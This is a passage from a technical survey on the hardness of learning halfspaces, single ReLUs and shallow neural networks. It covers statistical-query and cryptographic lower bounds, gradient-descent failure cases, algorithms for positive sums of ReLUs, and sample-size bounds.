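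The method extends to every non-polynomial activation and to products of up to r coordinates. An efficient SQ algorithm by Andoni, Dudeja, Hsu and Vodrahalli learns such products from clean labels, but with arbitrary labels the number of queries must grow as d^(Θ(r)) once ε is exponentially small in r.

### Labels in bands with vanishing moments

In *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020) independently reached similar conclusions without using networks. The labels alternate in parallel bands perpendicular to a secret direction v, as in the square-wave construction from Learning with Errors, but there are only a few bands, and their boundaries are chosen so that the low-order moments are exactly zero.

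An example with four bands has boundaries at −1.18, 0 and 1.18. Let z = v·x, which is a standard normal variable.

| Value of z | Label | Share of inputs | Halfspace z ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.18 | +1 | 12% | wrong |
| −1.18 to 0 | −1 | 38% | right |
| 0 to 1.18 | +1 | 38% | right |
| above 1.18 | −1 | 12% | wrong |

The averages of y, y·z and y·z² are all zero, so no polynomial of degree 2 or less is correlated with the labels. If the same bands are placed along another direction u, the correlation between the two label functions is at most |u·v|³, because the lower-order terms of their Hermite expansions vanish. With d = 10,000, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.01, so the correlation is about one in a million or less. Exponentially many directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and they give exponentially many nearly uncorrelated targets.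 Yet the halfspace in the table is wrong on only 24% of inputs, so an agnostic learner with ε = 0.1 must do much better than chance.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for every r there is a function with at most r boundaries whose moments of order below r vanish. Apart from a constant, such a function is a sum of r halfspaces with plus or minus signs. The function's correlation with itself is 1, so at least one of the halfspaces, or its reverse, has correlation at least 1/r with the function. Setting r proportional to 1/ε shows that learning halfspaces takes at least d^(Ω(1/ε)) queries of tolerance d^(−Ω(1/ε)). For ReLUs, the same approach gives an exponent that is an unspecified power of 1/ε.

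Neither of the two 2020 results implies the other. At similar tolerances and fixed ε, Goel and colleagues' lower bound on the number of queries is exponential in d, while that of Diakonikolas and colleagues is polynomial. The band construction is more direct and led to a sharper result a year later.

### Polynomial degree determines the cost

The guarantee of a 1/r correlation is loose. In the band example, r = 3 and the correlation is 0.52, which is larger than 1/3. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) determined the best possible correlation in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*.

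Let f be the halfspace, and let g be any labelling function with values between −1 and 1 that has zero correlation with every polynomial of degree at most r. For any such polynomial p,

E[f·g] = E[(f − p)·g] ≤ E|f − p|.

The correlation between f and g is therefore at most the average distance from f to the nearest polynomial. Diakonikolas and colleagues used duality for linear programs over functions to prove that some g reaches this limit. In the example, the polynomial 0.85z is at an average distance of 0.52 from the halfspace. The halfspace's correlation with the band labels is also 0.52, so no other labelling with the same vanishing moments could have a higher correlation with the halfspace.

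The same distance determines the running time of the standard algorithm, which fits a polynomial to the labels. If some polynomial of degree r is close to f, the algorithm succeeds in time d^(O(r)). If no such polynomial exists, some labelling g correlates with f but is hard for SQ algorithms, and SQ learning takes d^(Ω(r)). For halfspaces the distance falls as 1/√r, so the upper and lower bounds both have exponents of order 1/ε², and no SQ method can improve the standard algorithm's exponent by more than a constant factor.

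For real-valued units, the answer depends on the kind of query. The table shows the order of the exponent of d for one unit on Gaussian inputs.

| Unit | Goel and colleagues, all SQ | Diakonikolas and colleagues (2021), all SQ | Diakonikolas and colleagues (2021), correlational | Polynomial regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | 1/ε | 1/ε² | same as all SQ | 1/ε² |
| ReLU | ε^(−1/12) | 1/ε | 1/ε^(4/3) | 1/ε^(4/3) |
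| Sigmoid | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | log²(1/ε) | log²(1/ε) |

Goel and colleagues measure error for ReLUs and sigmoids by correlation, while the 2021 bounds use root-mean-square error. If the best ReLU has a root-mean-square error of 0.5, an error of 0.5 + ε corresponds to a squared loss of 0.25 + ε + ε², so the two scales nearly agree. They differ more when the best ReLU fits almost perfectly.

Gradient descent on squared loss is a correlational SQ method, and polynomial regression is optimal among such methods up to constants in the exponent. The gap between the exponents 1/ε and 1/ε^(4/3) leaves open the possibility of a faster SQ algorithm for ReLUs that uses the labels in ways other than through correlations.

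### Gradient descent on one unit

The first unconditional result on training a single ReLU came from the sparse-parity reduction. That reduction only rescales the inputs, recodes the labels and deletes coordinates, so it turns an SQ learner for ReLUs into an SQ learner for parities. The counting argument proves unconditionally that no efficient SQ learner for parities exists. Goel and colleagues concluded in 2019 that gradient descent cannot reach the best ReLU in polynomial time, even on Gaussian inputs. Their bound is d^(Ω(log(1/ε))) correlational queries of inverse-polynomial tolerance, so it assumes gradients with at least that much error. Soltanolkotabi's proof that gradient descent finds a ReLU on Gaussian inputs therefore needs its assumption of clean labels, or at least some restriction on the noise.

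Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, constructed a distribution on which training a single ReLU almost always fails, even though some ReLU fits every label. The inputs are d points, one on each coordinate axis, and the target unit outputs 1/√d on all of them. Each point affects only its own weight. If that weight starts with the wrong sign, the unit's output and gradient at the point are both 0, so the weight never moves. The points are placed so that each weight starts with the wrong sign with probability at least one half. With d = 100, the chance that fewer than 25 weights start with the wrong sign is below one in a million.

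The loss, defined with a factor of one half, then stays above 1/(8d) however long training runs. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 1/(2d), so training leaves at least a quarter of that loss. Linear programming would find the target unit immediately.

Gradient methods fail even on Gaussian inputs if the activation is periodic, like a cosine. The gradient, averaged over the inputs, is almost the same for every target direction. Its variance across targets is exponentially small in the dimension d, so following it gives almost no information about the target.

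Yehudai and Shamir then show that gradient descent can succeed if the input density is bounded below near the origin in every two-dimensional plane, and the activation never decreases and has a positive slope just above zero. Standard Gaussian inputs and ReLUs meet these conditions. Under them, the downhill direction points towards the target unless the current weights point almost exactly away from it. If the inputs also have bounded length, gradient descent from a small random start succeeds with probability close to one half. For a ReLU and inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction, such as Gaussian inputs, the continuous-time version succeeds with probability close to 1. The proof covers labels with independent zero-mean noise but not arbitrary labels, which is consistent with the SQ bounds.

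Other training schemes come close to the SQ limit. For inputs on the unit sphere, Vempala and Wilmes train only the output weights of a network with d^(O(r)) random sigmoid units. They prove that gradient descent gets within ε of the best polynomial of degree r for any bounded odd target. Their lower bound of d^(Ω(r)) queries shows that no SQ algorithm does much better, although about r·log d examples are enough information-theoretically.

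### Parities that are fixed in advance

An SQ lower bound shows that every efficient SQ algorithm fails on some parity, but the hard parity may depend on the algorithm. The bound therefore does not explain the common observation that standard networks fail to learn the parity of all d bits, which is a single function known in advance. An algorithm that always outputs this parity learns it trivially, so explaining the failure requires a theorem about a particular training method.

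*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a lower bound for perturbed gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise at every step. The inputs are uniformly random bits, the weights start out Gaussian, and the target is the parity of any fixed set of s bits. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with s + 1 units can compute this parity exactly. But when training maximises the correlation between the network and the parity, the correlation stays below e^(−s/18) with high probability unless the width, the number of steps or another training parameter is exponential in s. The theorem requires s to be at least 72 times a logarithm of these quantities, so it applies to parities of hundreds of bits or more.

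The gradient for each hidden unit depends on the correlation between the parity and a halfspace with that unit's current weights. This correlation can be as large as an inverse polynomial in s if the weights are equal on the s relevant bits and zero elsewhere, but for random weights its mean square is below 6e^(−s/4). The gradient is then much smaller than the added noise, so the weights drift at random and almost never reach the region where the gradient is useful.

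Shoshani and Shamir extend the result to squared loss for a single ReLU. When s is even and at least 4, some ReLU has a loss of at most 1 − 1/(8s²), but training leaves the loss exponentially close to 1, which is the loss of always predicting zero. Their method does not yet handle squared loss for networks with several units, because the weights may lose the symmetry that the proof relies on. The noise in their theorem is random, so the objection about adversarial oracles does not apply.

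### Algorithms outside the model

SQ lower bounds need no computational hardness assumptions, but they cannot on their own establish that a problem is hard, because they do not cover algorithms that combine individual examples exactly. For example, Gaussian elimination learns noiseless parities over d bits in polynomial time from about d examples, even though SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries.

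*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) gives a similar exception among continuous functions. The input x is Gaussian in d dimensions and the label is cos(2πγ·w·x), where w is a secret unit vector and γ is a known frequency of order √d or more. Earlier work had shown that gradient methods and SQ algorithms fail on this function even with clean labels. The paper's algorithm needs only d + 1 examples.

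Each label determines γ·w·x up to its sign and an unknown whole number of periods. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so some known linear combination of them is zero, and the same combination of the values γ·w·x is also zero. This gives one equation with known real coefficients whose unknowns are the signs and the whole numbers. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász lattice reduction algorithm recovers these unknowns in polynomial time, and linear algebra then yields w.

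The method breaks down when the labels are even slightly noisy. The theorem allows errors of only about e^(−d³), ignoring logarithms, which for d = 100 means labels accurate to some 400,000 decimal digits. Song and colleagues also prove that once the noise is as large as an inverse polynomial in d, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions unless quantum computers can efficiently solve worst-case lattice problems.

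An agnostic learner must tolerate far more noise than this, so neither algorithm is direct evidence against the hardness of agnostic learning. For halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, reductions from Learning with Errors give nearly the same exponent as the SQ bounds and cover every algorithm. This agreement is the best reason to think that the SQ exponent comes from the problem itself and not just from restricting algorithms to averages. For a single ReLU, the evidence against general algorithms is weaker because the exponent from Learning with Errors is lower.

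The uncertainty is greatest for SGD. Emmanuel Abbe, Colin Sandon and collaborators showed that SGD can learn any parity if the network's architecture and starting weights are designed so that training carries out Gaussian elimination. No such theorem exists for the networks people normally use. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that SGD fails on large parities for a very broad class of architectures, but they neither prove this nor specify the exact class.

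## Networks with several units, with and without label noise

For a single ReLU on Gaussian inputs, all known hardness comes from label noise, because gradient descent finds the unit in polynomial time when the labels are clean. But some networks with several units are hard to learn even from clean labels. In those cases OPT and the Bayes risk are both zero, so switching from one benchmark to the other does not help the learner.

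### Clean labels and gradient descent

*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) constructs a family of one-hidden-layer networks that gradient descent on squared loss fails to learn efficiently. Each network reads only s of the d input coordinates. It has k = 2^s hidden units, one for each way of assigning a plus or minus sign to those coordinates. Each unit sums the s coordinates with its own signs, divides by √s and applies a ReLU. Its output weight is the product of its signs, so half the units have weight +1 and half −1.

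When s = 2, the four units combine into (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2. This equals √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. The network is a continuous version of a parity, since for any s, reversing the sign of one of the chosen coordinates reverses the sign of the output, and reversing the sign of any other coordinate does not affect the output.

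If two networks depend on different sets of s coordinates, some coordinate belongs to only one of the sets, and flipping its sign flips the sign of the product of the two outputs. The Gaussian distribution is symmetric about zero, so this product has mean zero. The networks are therefore uncorrelated, and the counting argument for parities applies to them.

With d = 1,000 and s = 6, each network has 64 units, and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ such networks. (For ReLUs, s must be even, because the units cancel completely when s is odd and greater than 1.) The average squared output is 0.43, so a correlational query with tolerance 0.001 eliminates at most 430,000 candidates, and the learner needs over three billion queries. In general, the learner needs d^(Ω(log k)) queries, which is superpolynomial when k grows as a power of d. Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis independently found a family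 that requires d^(Ω(k)) queries.

Gradient descent on squared loss needs only correlational queries, whatever network it trains, so extra width does not help. Goel and colleagues tested this by training a network of 1,280 ReLUs on 6,000 examples of a target with 14 inputs and 256 ReLUs. The training error fell close to zero, but the test error stayed high. The target depended on eight of the 14 inputs, which can be chosen in only 3,003 ways, so a program designed for this family of targets could have found the right one by trying every choice.

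The theorem does not cover SQ algorithms that use real-valued labels in other ways. If the units are tanh instead of ReLU, two different networks in the family give the same output with probability zero. A learner can then list all the candidates and query the fraction of examples that exactly match some network in the first half of the list. The answer is 1 if the target is in that half and 0 otherwise, so 50 such queries, halving the list each time, are enough for 10¹⁵ candidates. Each query takes enormous computation, but the SQ model counts only queries. Vempala and Wilmes showed that this kind of method works whenever any two functions in the class agree with probability zero. It fails if the labels are random ±1 values whose average for each input is the network's output, and Goel and colleagues prove a lower bound for all SQ algorithms in that case.

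### Two hidden layers

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, extend the hardness results to noise-free labels by adding a second hidden layer. They prove that learning such networks on Gaussian inputs to a squared error that is an inverse polynomial in d requires every SQ algorithm to use either superpolynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. The proof uses no unproved assumption.

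Their proof extends a method that Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi introduced in 2021. It starts from a function f of random bits that is hard to learn, such as a parity, with values between 0 and 1. As in the reduction from sparse parities, each bit becomes the sign of a Gaussian coordinate. But a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot compute the sign of a coordinate near zero and cannot fit the original labels exactly.

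Daniely and Vardi's solution is to switch the network off at the troublesome points. The network computes a soft sign for each coordinate, which equals the true sign except in a narrow margin around zero. It also computes a penalty, which is large whenever some coordinate lies in its margin. The target is then

max(0, f(soft signs) − penalty).

The reduction has to produce this value for every example without knowing f, so it computes the new label max(0, y − penalty) from the old label y. The new label always equals the required value. If no coordinate is in its margin, the soft signs are the original bits, so f returns y and the two agree. If at least one coordinate is in its margin, the penalty is larger than both y and the output of f, so the new label and the required value are both 0.

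The soft signs and the final maximum each add a hidden layer, so Daniely and Vardi needed three layers in total. Chen and colleagues use one fewer layer when f depends only on a single number that takes few values, as a parity depends only on how many bits are 1. The size of their network grows slightly faster than any polynomial in the number n of bits, so they make the hard function depend on only n of the d coordinates, with n much smaller than d. With n = (log₂ d)², for instance, the network is still smaller than a polynomial in d, while an SQ learner for parities on n bits needs d^(Ω(log d)) queries. The halving search also fails, because all these networks output 0 at the same troublesome points and therefore any two of them agree on a substantial share of inputs.

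SQ lower bounds do not cover SGD, and an unconditional lower bound for SGD on arbitrary networks would prove P ≠ NP, because Abbe and Sandon's specially designed networks let SGD simulate any polynomial-time learner. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a cryptographic version, based on the Learning with Rounding (LWR) problem. LWR replaces the random errors of Learning with Errors with deterministic rounding, so the label is a fixed function of the input and the secret, with no noise. If the modulus q is 101, for example, the label might give only which tenth of the range from 0 to 100 contains their inner product modulo q. A polynomial-time learner for two-hidden-layer networks on Gaussian inputs would solve LWR, with q polynomial in the dimension, in slightly more than polynomial time.

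The known proofs that LWR is as hard as Learning with Errors for such q require the number of examples to be bounded in advance. Qian avoids this with a different rounding rule and bases the hardness on worst-case lattice problems. The reduction from those problems to the rounding problem has a computer-checked proof. The theorem rules out even a squared error of 1/100, while always predicting the average label gives about 1/12. The inputs are uniform over a finite grid of whole numbers, so the theorem does not cover Gaussian inputs.

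Shallow networks are much easier to learn when the learner can choose its own inputs. In that setting, a 2021 algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka learns any one-hidden-layer ReLU network in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues show that, if Learning with Errors is hard, choosing inputs is not enough to learn networks above some constant depth efficiently.

### One hidden layer with a little noise

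The evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn networks with one hidden layer on Gaussian inputs requires some label noise. It starts with the theorem of Song and colleagues on the noisy cosine unit. The theorem also covers any other unit φ(γ·w·x) where w is a secret unit vector, γ is at least 2√d, and φ has period 1 and a bounded slope.

The reduction only applies φ to the labels from continuous Learning with Errors. These labels have the form γ·w·x + ξ modulo 1, where ξ is a small error. Since φ has period 1, the new label is φ(γ·w·x + ξ). If φ has slope at most 1, this label differs from the clean value φ(γ·w·x) by at most |ξ|. A learner that beat constant predictions by an inverse polynomial would therefore solve continuous Learning with Errors.

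The difficulty is again computational. Song and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm that learns the cosine unit from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, even when the noise is a small constant.

The label error in this reduction depends on the input, so the proof has to treat it as adversarial. A wide ReLU network can approximate a periodic unit, so the hardness extends to one-hidden-layer networks, but the approximation error also counts as adversarial noise. This left open whether learning is still hard when the noise is random. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) showed that it is in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, by changing two steps of the proof.

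First, they add Gaussian noise much larger than ξ to each label, which makes the shift caused by ξ almost undetectable. If ξ has standard deviation 10⁻⁸ and the added noise has standard deviation 0.001, then 1,000 examples give an advantage of at most about 0.004 in detecting the shift. The learner can therefore hardly distinguish the labels from clean values plus Gaussian noise.

Second, they choose φ to be a triangle wave with slopes of +1 and −1, which a ReLU network can match exactly on a bounded interval. Each bend takes one ReLU, so 4R + 2 units reproduce the wave from −R to R and output 0 outside that interval. With d = 100 and γ = 20, the argument γ·w·x has standard deviation 20, so a network with R = 100 and 402 units equals the wave on all but about one input in two million. In general, a width slightly above √(d·log d) is enough.

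In this theorem the data follow the conditional-mean model: the average label at each input is the output of a network in the class, and the noise can have any inverse-polynomial size. OPT equals the Bayes risk, and no efficient algorithm beats a constant prediction by even an inverse-polynomial amount. Li and colleagues extend the result to noise as small as 2^(−d^η) for any η below 1/2, under the stronger assumption that lattice problems remain hard even when much cruder approximations are allowed. With less noise than that, an algorithm that needs extremely precise labels might work, as lattice reduction does for the cosine unit.

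The next table lists the results for polynomial-size networks. The inputs are Gaussian in every row except Qian's.

| Result | Hidden layers | Label noise | Algorithms ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 1 | none | correlational SQ | none |
| Song and colleagues | 1 | small, adversarial | all efficient | worst-case lattice problems |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | small, random | all efficient | worst-case lattice problems |
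| Chen and colleagues | 2 | none | all efficient SQ | none |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | none | all efficient | Learning with Rounding |
| Qian | 2 | none | all efficient | worst-case lattice problems |
| Daniely and Vardi | 3 | none | all efficient | local pseudorandom generators |

### Sums of ReLUs with positive weights

The hard one-hidden-layer networks all have output weights of both signs. If no output weight is negative and the units have no thresholds, the function is β₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + β_k·ReLU(w_k·x), with each β_i at least 0 and each w_i of length 1. For Gaussian inputs, *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2020) gives an algorithm that learns this class in time (k/ε)^(O(log² k)), times a polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. A 2025 algorithm takes time polynomial in d and k but exponential in a power of 1/ε.

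*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. It needs no assumption about the hidden directions w_i, which may be nearly parallel or linearly dependent.

The algorithm finds these directions with Hermite polynomials, the mutually uncorrelated polynomials from the sparse-parity reduction. Take any unit vector v and an even degree p. Apply the Hermite polynomial of degree p to v·x, multiply by the label and average over the data. After division by a known constant, the result is

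β₁(w₁·v)^p + … + β_k(w_k·v)^p.

Raising w·v to a high even power makes the term small for every unit whose direction is far from both v and −v. A unit at 8 degrees from v has w·v = 0.99, and 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. A unit at 60 degrees has w·v = 0.5, and 0.5²⁰ is about one in a million. So if all the β_i are 1 and p = 20, the sum is large when some hidden direction is close to v or −v, and close to zero when all 100 units are at least 60 degrees from both.

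This gives a test for a candidate v, but d dimensions contain too many directions to test them all. Diakonikolas and colleagues generate candidates from a matrix version of the same average. For a random probe vector u, the data give an estimate of the sum of β_i(w_i·u)^(2p)·w_i·w_iᵀ, a d × d matrix. Suppose u is twice as well aligned with w₁ as with any other hidden direction. With 2p = 20 and equal β_i, the w₁ term has about a million times the weight of any other, so the matrix's leading eigenvector is almost parallel to w₁. Repeating this with a polynomial number of random probes produces a list with a rough match for every direction that matters.

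Estimating the matrix accurately enough is difficult because the terms are small and the sampling error grows quickly with p if the probe is an ordinary Gaussian vector. The algorithm therefore uses probes with complex entries. One typical error term is proportional to the sum of the squares of the probe's entries. With d = 1,000, the average squared magnitude of this sum is about a million for a real Gaussian probe but about 8,000 for a complex one, because the squares of the real and imaginary parts largely cancel. The algorithm also never writes out the full array of d^(2p+2) averages.

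The algorithm then refines the rough matches in rounds. For each candidate v, it keeps mostly examples in which v·x is small and rescales that coordinate. The result is again Gaussian data labelled by a positive sum of ReLUs, but the part of each hidden direction along v has shrunk. If a hidden direction is one degree away from v, mainly the difference between the two remains. The algorithm estimates that difference by running the rough search on the new data, and a small step in that direction reduces the angle by a constant factor. After each round, it tests the candidates and discards near-duplicates, which leaves at most k. After about log(k/ε) rounds, a convex least-squares fit finds the output weights. The predictor is a linear function plus at most k absolute values.

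Shortly before, Zheng had posted a paper with essentially the same main theorem. It is unclear whether the two papers are independent. Diakonikolas and colleagues write that they had worked on their ideas for over two years, and point to core techniques, unusual terms and arbitrary constants that appear in both papers. Zheng credits the method of estimating high-order moments to earlier work by Diakonikolas and Kane.

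Zheng's theorem also allows the label noise to depend on the input, provided that its average is zero at each input and its overall variance is finite. The output is a positive ReLU network with at most 2k units. A second theorem covers arbitrary labels, with an error bound that grows with k. It is consistent with the hardness of ReLU regression, which is the case k = 1, because it does not guarantee error OPT + ε. The known hardness for positive sums therefore comes entirely from labels whose average, as a function of the input, lies outside the class.

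### Output weights of both signs

Positive weights matter because they prevent cancellation. When p is even, every term in the sum of β_i(w_i·v)^p is at least zero, so the other terms cannot cancel the contribution of a unit close to v. With mixed signs, two units can cancel each other. In the orthogonal family, the units cancel so that the network has no correlation with any polynomial of degree below s.

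*Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) gives the example F(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU((u + v)·x), which is zero whenever u·x and v·x have the same sign. If the angle between u and v is 0.01 degrees, the signs differ on only one input in 18,000, so a learner with 1,000 examples will probably see only zeros. No algorithm can guarantee a small error relative to the size of such a function, however much computing time it has. When the output weights have mixed signs, the usual goal is therefore an absolute error of ε, assuming the magnitudes of those weights add up to at most 1.

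Diakonikolas and Kane reach this goal in time (dk/ε)^(O(k)) for clean labels or labels with independent zero-mean noise. Their algorithm estimates the Hermite averages up to a degree proportional to k and finds a small subspace outside which they are all close to zero. It then fits a polynomial within the subspace. The algorithm never computes the higher-degree averages, so the proof has to show that they are also small outside the subspace.

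With two units, let M_t = β₁z₁^t + β₂z₂^t, where z₁ and z₂ are between −1 and 1. These values satisfy a recurrence like the one for Fibonacci numbers, M_t = (z₁ + z₂)·M_(t−1) − z₁z₂·M_(t−2), so if M₀ and M₁ are tiny, the later values stay small. With k units, the first k values bound all later ones, up to a factor that grows only polynomially in t for fixed k.

This running time is polynomial for a fixed number of units, but the exponent grows with k. Correlational methods cannot do much better, given the lower bound of d^(Ω(k)) queries. The October 2026 algorithm for positive sums can also run on correlational queries alone, so it does not extend directly to mixed signs.

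Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the general problem as still open when the units have no thresholds. A fully polynomial algorithm would have to use the labels in some way other than through correlations. The cryptographic evidence does not settle whether such an algorithm exists, because the triangle wave of Li and colleagues needs a different threshold for every bend. Without thresholds, doubling the input doubles the output, so the network cannot oscillate along a line through the origin.

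## Sample-size lower bounds

The lower bounds discussed so far concern computing time or, for statistical-query algorithms, the number and precision of queries, so they do not restrict a learner with unlimited time and a finite sample. For most of the hard problems, a modest sample is enough to determine a good predictor, but finding it is computationally hard. A few obstacles come from limited data and apply to every algorithm, including brute-force search.

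### When the data are sufficient

For halfspaces, about d/ε² examples are enough for the additive guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate of one fixed halfspace on N examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). There are infinitely many halfspaces, but hyperplanes split N points in only about N^d ways. The splits depend on the sample, which requires an extra technical step, but otherwise we can add up the failure probabilities over these N^d cases. The total is small once N exceeds roughly d·log N/ε², and a finer argument removes the logarithm. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is 40,000.

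Similarly, about D/ε² examples are enough to learn bounded real-valued functions under squared loss, where D is the pseudodimension, a measure of how varied the functions in a class are. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, point out that known bounds on D keep this number manageable for ReLU networks.

Goel and colleagues prove, alongside their NP-hardness results, that 1024·k⁴·(1 + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for sums of k ReLUs in any dimension, if the inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1. Here δ is the allowed failure probability. For one ReLU, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 410,000 examples.

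The proof measures how well the class can fit independent random signs attached to N inputs. The best correlation that a linear function w·x can reach with these signs is the length of the average signed input. The signed inputs mostly cancel, so this length is about 1/√N or less, regardless of the dimension d. The ReLU and the squared loss only multiply this by constants. When some network in the class fits the labels exactly, about k²/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

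The bound on the weights is essential, as an example with a single input coordinate and the unit max(0, w·x) shows. Under distribution A, every input is x = 0.00001 with label 1, and w = 100,000 fits perfectly. Distribution B is the same except that one input in 100,000 is x = 1 with label 0. A sample of 1,000 examples from B contains no such input 99% of the time, and the learner then cannot tell B from A. A squared error below 0.25 under A requires w above 50,000. Under B, any such weight gives an output above 50,000 at x = 1 and a risk above 25,000, although w = 0 has a risk of at most 1.

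For any sample size, the numbers in the example can be made extreme enough that a proper learner fails. Ohad Shamir proved this for linear predictors in *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss* (2014). With bounded inputs, weights and labels, the number of examples needed is on the order of the smaller of 1/ε² and d/ε. An improper learner can avoid the failure in the example by clipping its outputs to between −1 and 1.

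### The slow rate for classes that are not convex

Under misclassification loss, the required sample size grows at least as fast as 1/ε². To choose between two predictors whose risks differ by ε, a learner must estimate an average to within about ε, and an average over N examples has noise of about 1/√N. *A Quadratic Sample Complexity Reduction for Agnostic Learning via Quantum Algorithms* (2023) gives log(1/δ)/ε² as the optimal order of the sample size for classical learners that output a member of the class.

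Under squared loss, the rate can be faster if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss* (Lee, Bartlett and Williamson, 1998) showed that learning a convex class with finite pseudodimension takes on the order of 1/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For a class that is not convex, the paper gave a lower bound of order ln(1/δ)/ε² for proper learners.

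The smallest example is a class of two constant predictors, −1 and +1. Suppose the labels are ±1 with mean μ = 0.05, so 52.5% of them are +1. A constant predictor c has risk 1 − 2μc + c².

| Constant | In the class | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | 2.1 |
| 0 | no | 1 |
| 0.05 | no | 0.9975 (the Bayes risk) |
| +1 | yes | 1.9 (OPT) |

A proper learner that picks −1 has a loss 0.2 above OPT. It can judge only by the average label, whose standard deviation after 400 examples is about 0.05, as large as the mean μ itself, so it still picks the wrong constant about 16% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes about 1,100 examples. In general, the wrong choice adds 4μ to the loss and avoiding it takes about 1/μ² examples, so an allowed excess loss of ε = 4μ requires about 16/ε² examples.

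Predicting the constant 0 requires no data, and its risk is 0.9 below OPT and 0.0025 above the Bayes risk. A learner that may output any constant from −1 to 1 can return the average label. Its expected excess over the Bayes risk shrinks as 1/N and is also 0.0025 after 400 examples.

The difference comes from how much excess risk a learner can incur by choosing wrongly between two predictors that are hard to tell apart. Suppose a predictor h is at mean squared distance v from the best member of the class. The variance of the difference between their losses on one example is then proportional to v, so a comparison on N examples has noise of about √(v/N). In a convex class, h has an excess risk of at least v. The learner can therefore detect the difference once v exceeds √(v/N), or equivalently 1/N, and undetected mistakes add little risk. In a nonconvex class, the excess risk can be much smaller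 than v, so the noise can hide a larger excess risk. For example, the constants −1 and +1 have v = 4, but their risks differ by only 0.2.

Single ReLUs do not form a convex class either. The average of max(0, x) and max(0, −x) is |x|/2, which is not a ReLU because it has nonzero slope on both sides of its kink. If the conditional mean is |x|/2 and x is Gaussian, the best units without a threshold are max(0, x/2) and max(0, −x/2), which fit equally well. A slight tilt in the conditional mean makes one of them better, and a proper learner must determine which.

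Such ties arise only when the conditional mean lies outside the class. If it lies inside, the excess risk of h equals its squared distance from the conditional mean, and the fast rate does not require convexity. Ties are unusual even outside the class. *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* shows that most conditional means allow fast rates, depending on how far they are from a point with several nearest members. The same paper identified a gap in the proof of the 1998 lower bound, and Lee and colleagues published a correction in 2008. The calculation with two constants does not depend on the general theorem.

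An improper learner can avoid the tie by mixing predictors. For a finite class of M predictors, *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* gives an excess risk of order (log M)/N under squared or logistic loss, but √((log M)/N) under misclassification loss. Mixing does not help there because misclassification loss is not curved. In the example with two constants, always predicting −1 errs 52.5% of the time and always predicting +1 errs 47.5%. The better constant is also the Bayes rule, so even an improper learner must identify it.

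Non-convexity therefore increases the number of samples a proper learner needs by a factor of about 1/ε. This increase matters in practice but does not rule out polynomial-time learning.

### Units that are rarely active

A ReLU max(0, w·x − t) with a large threshold t outputs zero on almost every input. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) studies how many labels it takes to learn such a unit on Gaussian inputs. Let p be the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active. If w has length 1 and t = 3.09, then p is 0.001.

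For a ReLU max(0, w·x − t), a zero label implies only that w·x ≤ t, while a positive label y gives the linear equation w·x − t = y. About d such equations determine w and t, so a learner needs about d/p random examples even without label noise, where p is the probability that the unit is active. When t is zero or negative, the unit is active on at least half the inputs, and about d examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

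Choosing the inputs can save most of these labels. The next table ignores constants and logarithmic factors, except for log m.

| How the learner gets labels | Noise | Labels needed | With d = 1,000 and p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | none | d/p | 1,000,000 |
| Requests from a pool of m random inputs | none | d/(p·log m) | about 50,000 if m is a billion |
| Requests for any input | none | d | 1,000 |
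| Requests for any input | tiny, adversarial | 1/p + d | 2,000 |

If the labels are clean and the learner can choose its inputs, it can find an active input almost immediately by taking any input x and requesting the labels of 1,000·x and −1,000·x. Unless w·x is very close to zero, one of the two is far on the active side. The labels of inputs near that point provide the linear equations.

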